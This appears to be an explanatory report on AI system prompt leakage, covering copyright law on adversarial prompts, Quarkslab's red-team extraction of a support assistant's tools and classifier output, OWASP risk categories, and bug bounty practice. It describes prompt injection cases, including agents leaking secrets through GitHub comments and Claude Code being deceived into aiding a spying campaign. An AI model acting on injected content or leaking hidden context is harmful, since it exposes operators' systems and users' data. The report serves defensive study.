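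Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. In 2024, supporters of AI research requested one for people who test models for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the office did not recommend it. In a passage that Pathway quoted in its defence, the office found that the section "does not inhibit the research described by proponents" where they used adversarial prompts or fine-tuning to get past a model's safeguards.

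The office's reason for refusing the exemption was fairly reassuring for researchers, since they don't need one to write an adversarial prompt if such a prompt is not circumvention. Pathway took the finding to mean that such prompts never count as circumvention, which goes a little further than the quoted sentence. A court may give weight to the office's view but does not have to follow it, and if a judge disagreed, researchers would have no exemption to rely on. The finding also doesn't address someone who breaks a password or returns under a new name after a ban. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

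The Reddit ruling could matter more to people who release extraction tools than to people who use them. Section 1201 also forbids trafficking, which means offering the public a tool designed to get around an access control. Loeb & Loeb reports that the court let Reddit's trafficking claim go ahead. The developers of JustAsk, whose code is public, are probably safe from such a claim as long as courts agree with the Copyright Office about adversarial prompts. If a court instead decided that a model's refusals are an access control, a free program built to overcome them would be an obvious target.

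Criminal charges are less of a worry. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But companies can still sue, and the policy might not cover studies of political bias or bad medical advice, which are not security research in the usual sense.

Products with restricted access are the hardest to study legally. Anyone can question Grok or ChatGPT under their own name, but a researcher auditing the version of OpenEvidence that doctors use could not register honestly without being a healthcare professional. The safest course would be to recruit a doctor with a real NPI and ask OpenEvidence for permission. Otherwise, the researcher could ask only two questions a week, and a different model would answer them.

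## Security testers and attackers: what a leaked prompt makes possible

OpenEvidence went to court over people who probed its chatbot without permission, but other companies hire people to attack their systems. These testers, called a red team, look for weaknesses so that the company can fix them before somebody else finds them. In November 2026 Quarkslab, a French security company, described one such exercise against a customer's support assistant. The assistant refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt. El Yadini (2026) reports in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* that the testers still obtained its tool calls, internal documents and the output of its safety classifier, the component that labels messages as safe or unsafe.

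### What came out of the support assistant

The assistant that Quarkslab tested consisted of several agents and a router that passed each customer's question to the right one. The testers made more than 200 attempts to extract internal information. In the first 129, they asked the assistant about itself in a dozen forms and got nothing. Later requests, which did not ask for the information directly, revealed the router and its agents, the tools and the details the model passed to them, the classifier's output, and procedures written for support staff.

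An attacker could learn from the tool calls what the assistant can look up and which details it needs to do so. The classifier's output could reveal whether a message was flagged, which would make it easier to adjust the next one. The staff procedures might help a fraudster sound convincing. These harms are hypothetical, since the testers were working for the owner on a pre-production version.

According to El Yadini, a rule in the system prompt "reads the question, not the answer". The model could recognise and refuse a question about its own workings, but the successful requests looked like ordinary business, so it answered them and included internal data in its answers. The model had this data because it needed it for its work, since an assistant can't report on an insurance claim without reading it.

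Quarkslab kept the customer's name and system confidential by demonstrating the leak on a copy, an assistant for an invented health insurer called MediFail Health. The copy had five agents, four tools and four made-up internal procedures. The testers didn't know which model the customer used, so they chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. El Yadini warns that the copy shows how the leak works, not how often it would succeed.

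The recommended fix is to filter the output, which El Yadini says is the only fix that keeps working. The copy shows why a filter is needed, because its software sent users whatever the model wrote without checking it. El Yadini does not blame LangChain, the open-source framework that connected the model to its tools and documents.

A filter works well for this leak because raw tool output has a recognisable form and customers have no use for it. Other leaks are harder to catch. *Hidden Context Exposure* (Eric, 2026), a post on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, describes a small test with Google's Gemma 4. Eric hid an invented policy in four places, including the system prompt and a tool's description, and asked the model for it 20 times. In 19 replies, the model revealed at least two of the policy's three facts, but a search for the policy's exact code word found only 10 of these leaks.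 In the other nine, the model had put a backslash before each underscore in the code word. A human reader would ignore the backslashes, but they prevented an exact match.

*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* shows that even when a model never reveals a secret directly, its replies can carry statistical traces of the hidden material, from which an attacker can infer sensitive information. A developer can reduce this risk by sending the model only the documents that the current question requires, since an attacker can't extract a document from the model's context if it was never there.

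### Which contents do the most harm

OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes four kinds of content that a prompt may expose: sensitive functionality (including keys and passwords), internal rules, filtering criteria, and user roles and permissions. OWASP does not rank them, but the table orders them roughly by how much harm an attacker would likely do with each, with the least harmful at the top.

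| Content | What an attacker gains | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and role | Almost nothing, though the company may be embarrassed | Windsurf's prompt about a mother's cancer treatment |
| Business rules | Knowledge of limits and exceptions to exploit | WhatsApp's notes about regulators, which embarrassed the company but gave attackers little |
| Filter wording | A text to work around | The prompt for OpenAI's Operator, which Rehberger obtained |
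| Tools and data | A map of what the assistant can reach | Quarkslab's exercise |
| Passwords or keys | Direct access to another system | Developers who cancelled leaked keys after Yang and colleagues alerted them |

An attacker can use passwords and keys from a leaked prompt immediately. Yang and colleagues' warnings to developers show that real products have had them in their prompts. Information about tools takes more work to exploit. For example, OWASP warns that if a prompt names the type of database behind a tool, an attacker can choose an attack suited to that type.

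The harm from leaking a business rule depends on what else enforces it. OWASP imagines a bank whose chatbot prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day, and warns that an attacker who reads the prompt could get around the limit. That is true only if the prompt is the bank's sole safeguard, and in that case an attacker could try to get the model to allow a larger payment without having seen the prompt. If the payment software also enforces the limit, the attacker learns only a figure that any customer would discover by trying to send more.

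OWASP agrees. It states in its entry that "disclosure of the system prompt itself does not present the real risk" and that the risk lies instead in the stored password or the missing permission check.

The order would be different if it were based on damage to a company's reputation. WhatsApp's notes held nothing that would help anyone break into an account, but they made news because they showed what the company didn't want its users to hear.

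### How much a leaked prompt helps an attacker

There is little direct evidence on what a leaked prompt makes possible. Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, in which the same attackers try the same target with and without seeing its prompt.

The closest measurement comes from *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), which tested injected instructions meant to make AI agents leak personal data they had seen during a task. Knowing the correct names of the user and the model raised the attacks' success by 4.1%, while wrong guesses lowered it slightly. Choosing the most effective of several attack wordings for each task raised success by 2.5%.

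A system prompt often contains such names, and Grok's began with the user's name. But names are a small part of a prompt, and a list of tools or permissions may well be more useful to an attacker. The 4.1% is therefore some evidence that knowing the target helps, but it doesn't measure how much a whole prompt would help.

Known incidents don't settle the question either. Serpa and colleagues collected attacks on AI products. In 2023 a user got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new Tahoe as a "legally binding offer". In 2024 a message planted in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI leak data from private ones. In 2025 state-sponsored hackers persuaded Claude Code that it worked for a legitimate security firm, and it carried out 80–90% of a spying campaign against roughly 30 companies, banks and government agencies. Serpa and colleagues mention no leaked prompt in these cases.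 The attackers may have prepared in ways that never became public, but nothing in the accounts suggests they needed the prompt.

Another case on the list is HouYi, a 2023 attack method that worked on 31 of the 36 commercial applications tested. It obtained hidden prompts and also allowed unrestricted use of the underlying models, which an application's developer may have to pay for.

The public record may also be too short to show a pattern. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that in August 2026 prompt injection topped OWASP's list for the third year in a row, despite relatively few recorded incidents.

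### Is the prompt worth hiding?

Security companies often describe a leaked prompt as reconnaissance, the stage at which an attacker studies a target before attacking it. Akamai, an American internet security company, tested how much an attacker could learn through reconnaissance. Its researchers asked assistants on more than 170 public websites single, plain questions, without trying to extract any system prompts.

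| What the researchers asked about | Questions answered | Answers that said yes |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Not applicable |
| What it must refuse | 40% | Not applicable |
| Whether it can search documents | 54% | 100% |
| Whether it takes in content from other systems | 56% | 37% |
| Whether it has private or confidential data | 73% | 0% |
| Whether it can act through connected tools | 45% | 24% |

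Akamai counts an answer as a success for the questioner even when the answer is no. Multiplying the two columns shows that the assistant admitted having tools in response to only about 11% of the questions about them, and answered yes to about 21% of the questions about other systems.

The answers may not have been true, either. The researchers looked more closely at some of the assistants that denied having private data and found that they would have needed such data for the tasks they said they could do. Assistants could be wrong about their tools in the same way. Akamai did not test whether any of the answers made a later attack more successful, and it sells a product meant to detect this kind of probing.

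Writing for Akamai, Meiri (2026) argues in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that OWASP has now formally recognised the risk. In the new edition, which is based partly on research into thousands of real incidents, OWASP (2026) renamed "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure" and widened the category to include tool descriptions, retrieved policies, user roles and workflow rules. Under this definition, Quarkslab's target had a serious leak even though it did not reveal its system prompt. Meiri describes the category as more prominent than before, although it moved from seventh place to eighth.

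Willison takes nearly the opposite view of secrecy. After reading Zhang and colleagues' work on reconstructing prompts from ordinary answers, he wrote in 2024 that "it's not worth trying to protect your system prompts". He compares them to the code a website sends to a visitor's browser. The owner can scramble that code, but should expect a determined visitor to read it. A customer could also change the code, so an online shop's own server has to check the price of an order.

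Akamai's results arguably support Willison. If an attacker can learn what an assistant does by asking politely, hiding the prompt conceals less than its owner might hope. OWASP likewise wrote in the 2025 edition of its list that attackers will almost certainly work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the product.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that prompts shouldn't contain passwords, but they disagree about whether hiding the rest is worth the money. Akamai's best argument is that a series of probing questions can serve as an early warning, even if each answer is harmless. However, customers also ask what an assistant can do, and their questions can look like probing. Nayan and colleagues' monitor had a false-alarm rate of up to 3.4%, which would mean 340 false alarms for a service that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day. A detector tuned to polite questions might raise more.

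According to Eric's account of the 2026 list, OWASP treats hidden context as something that can make other attacks worse, though it may be neither how an attacker gets in nor the final damage. That seems about right given the evidence so far, and it means a developer with limited time should fix permissions before trying to conceal the prompt.

### Controls outside the prompt

The tests on real models showed that warnings written into a prompt reduce leaks but don't reliably prevent them. OWASP therefore advises developers to keep keys, database names and permission structures in systems that the model cannot directly access. It also recommends that ordinary software, not the model, decide who may do what, because software applies the same rule every time and people can audit it. Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with only the access its task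 requires.

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's assistant about a claim. The model can request the claim, but a separate program first checks that it belongs to the logged-in customer. That program fetches the record with a password the model never receives and returns only the fields needed for an answer. Another program checks the reply before the customer sees it. If the prompt leaks, an attacker learns that the assistant can look up claims, but still can't open anyone else's.

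Serpa and colleagues give similar advice. Some developers use a second language model as a final check on whether a reply or action is acceptable. Serpa and colleagues warn against letting this model decide anything important by itself. An attacker may be able to mislead it in much the same way as the first.

Developers will keep some instructions in prompts rather than software, because no simple program can check whether a reply is friendly or explains a refund clearly. These are mostly the instructions that do the least harm if they leak.

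Moving a password out of the prompt is not enough if an agent can still reach it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes attacks by the researcher Aonan Guan on three programming agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each reads material from GitHub, where outsiders can often write comments and suggest changes. Guan showed that prompt injection could make the agents reveal access keys and other secrets.

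### How testers find the gaps first

Quarkslab's exercise shows why a red team needs to repeat its attempts. A model may refuse a request twice and comply the third time, so one failed attempt proves little. The testers used PyRIT, a free tool, to send series of messages and inspect the replies. They then repeated the promising messages by hand in new conversations until they could reproduce the result reliably. Repetition also reduces the risk of mistaking an invented answer for a leak. The customer had agreed to the exercise, so the testers did not face the legal risks of probing a company's product uninvited.

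A researcher who wasn't invited to test a system can report a flaw privately to its developer and publish later. The researchers who developed HouYi did something like this, and ten of the affected companies confirmed the flaws, which was also evidence that the attack had worked as described.

Many companies encourage such reports with bug bounties, but a leaked prompt alone usually earns little or nothing. Microsoft's bounties for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot both list attempts to leak the system prompt among the issues that typically receive no award. Microsoft also normally pays nothing for prompt injection that affects only the attacker. A tester might be paid for showing that a planted email can be used to steal another person's data, but normally not for tricking Copilot into ignoring its rules in their own chat.

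Google (2023) published slightly more generous criteria that October, though it may have revised them since. Extracting a prompt qualified only if the text contained sensitive information. This fits OWASP's view that the contents matter more than the leak, but testers risk doing work that doesn't qualify, since they can't know whether a prompt contains anything sensitive until they have extracted it.

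OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a rule about prompt leaks alone. Anthropic would have little reason to pay for the core prompts of its chat apps, because they are already on its website. It may have more reason to pay for the unpublished tool instructions, though people have posted those for free.

Independent programmes draw similar distinctions. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty covering many companies' models, rates prompt extraction as low severity and notes that prompts are not always confidential. In its list of models, it marks the category as not applicable to Gemini, Meta's models and Microsoft Copilot. YesWeHack's staff separate a "cosmetic prompt leak" from an injection that an attacker could exploit, according to the company's *Testing AI-powered systems at scale via Bug Bounty, part 2*.

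A prompt leak can still count as a vulnerability when ordinary software causes it. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026) records a flaw in Open WebUI, a program organisations can use to run their own chatbots. Whenever an ordinary user logged in, the program sent administrators' system prompts to the user's browser. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10. The score is based on a serious loss of confidentiality, whatever the prompts contained. A developer can fix this kind of leak with a permission check, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model will never repeat its instructions.

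One weakness of bounties is that a company can pay for a report without telling anyone about the flaw. Anthropic paid Guan $100, GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. According to The Next Web, none of them published a warning or requested a CVE, the public reference number that security staff use to track a flaw. People running older versions of the three agents therefore had no way of knowing they needed to update.
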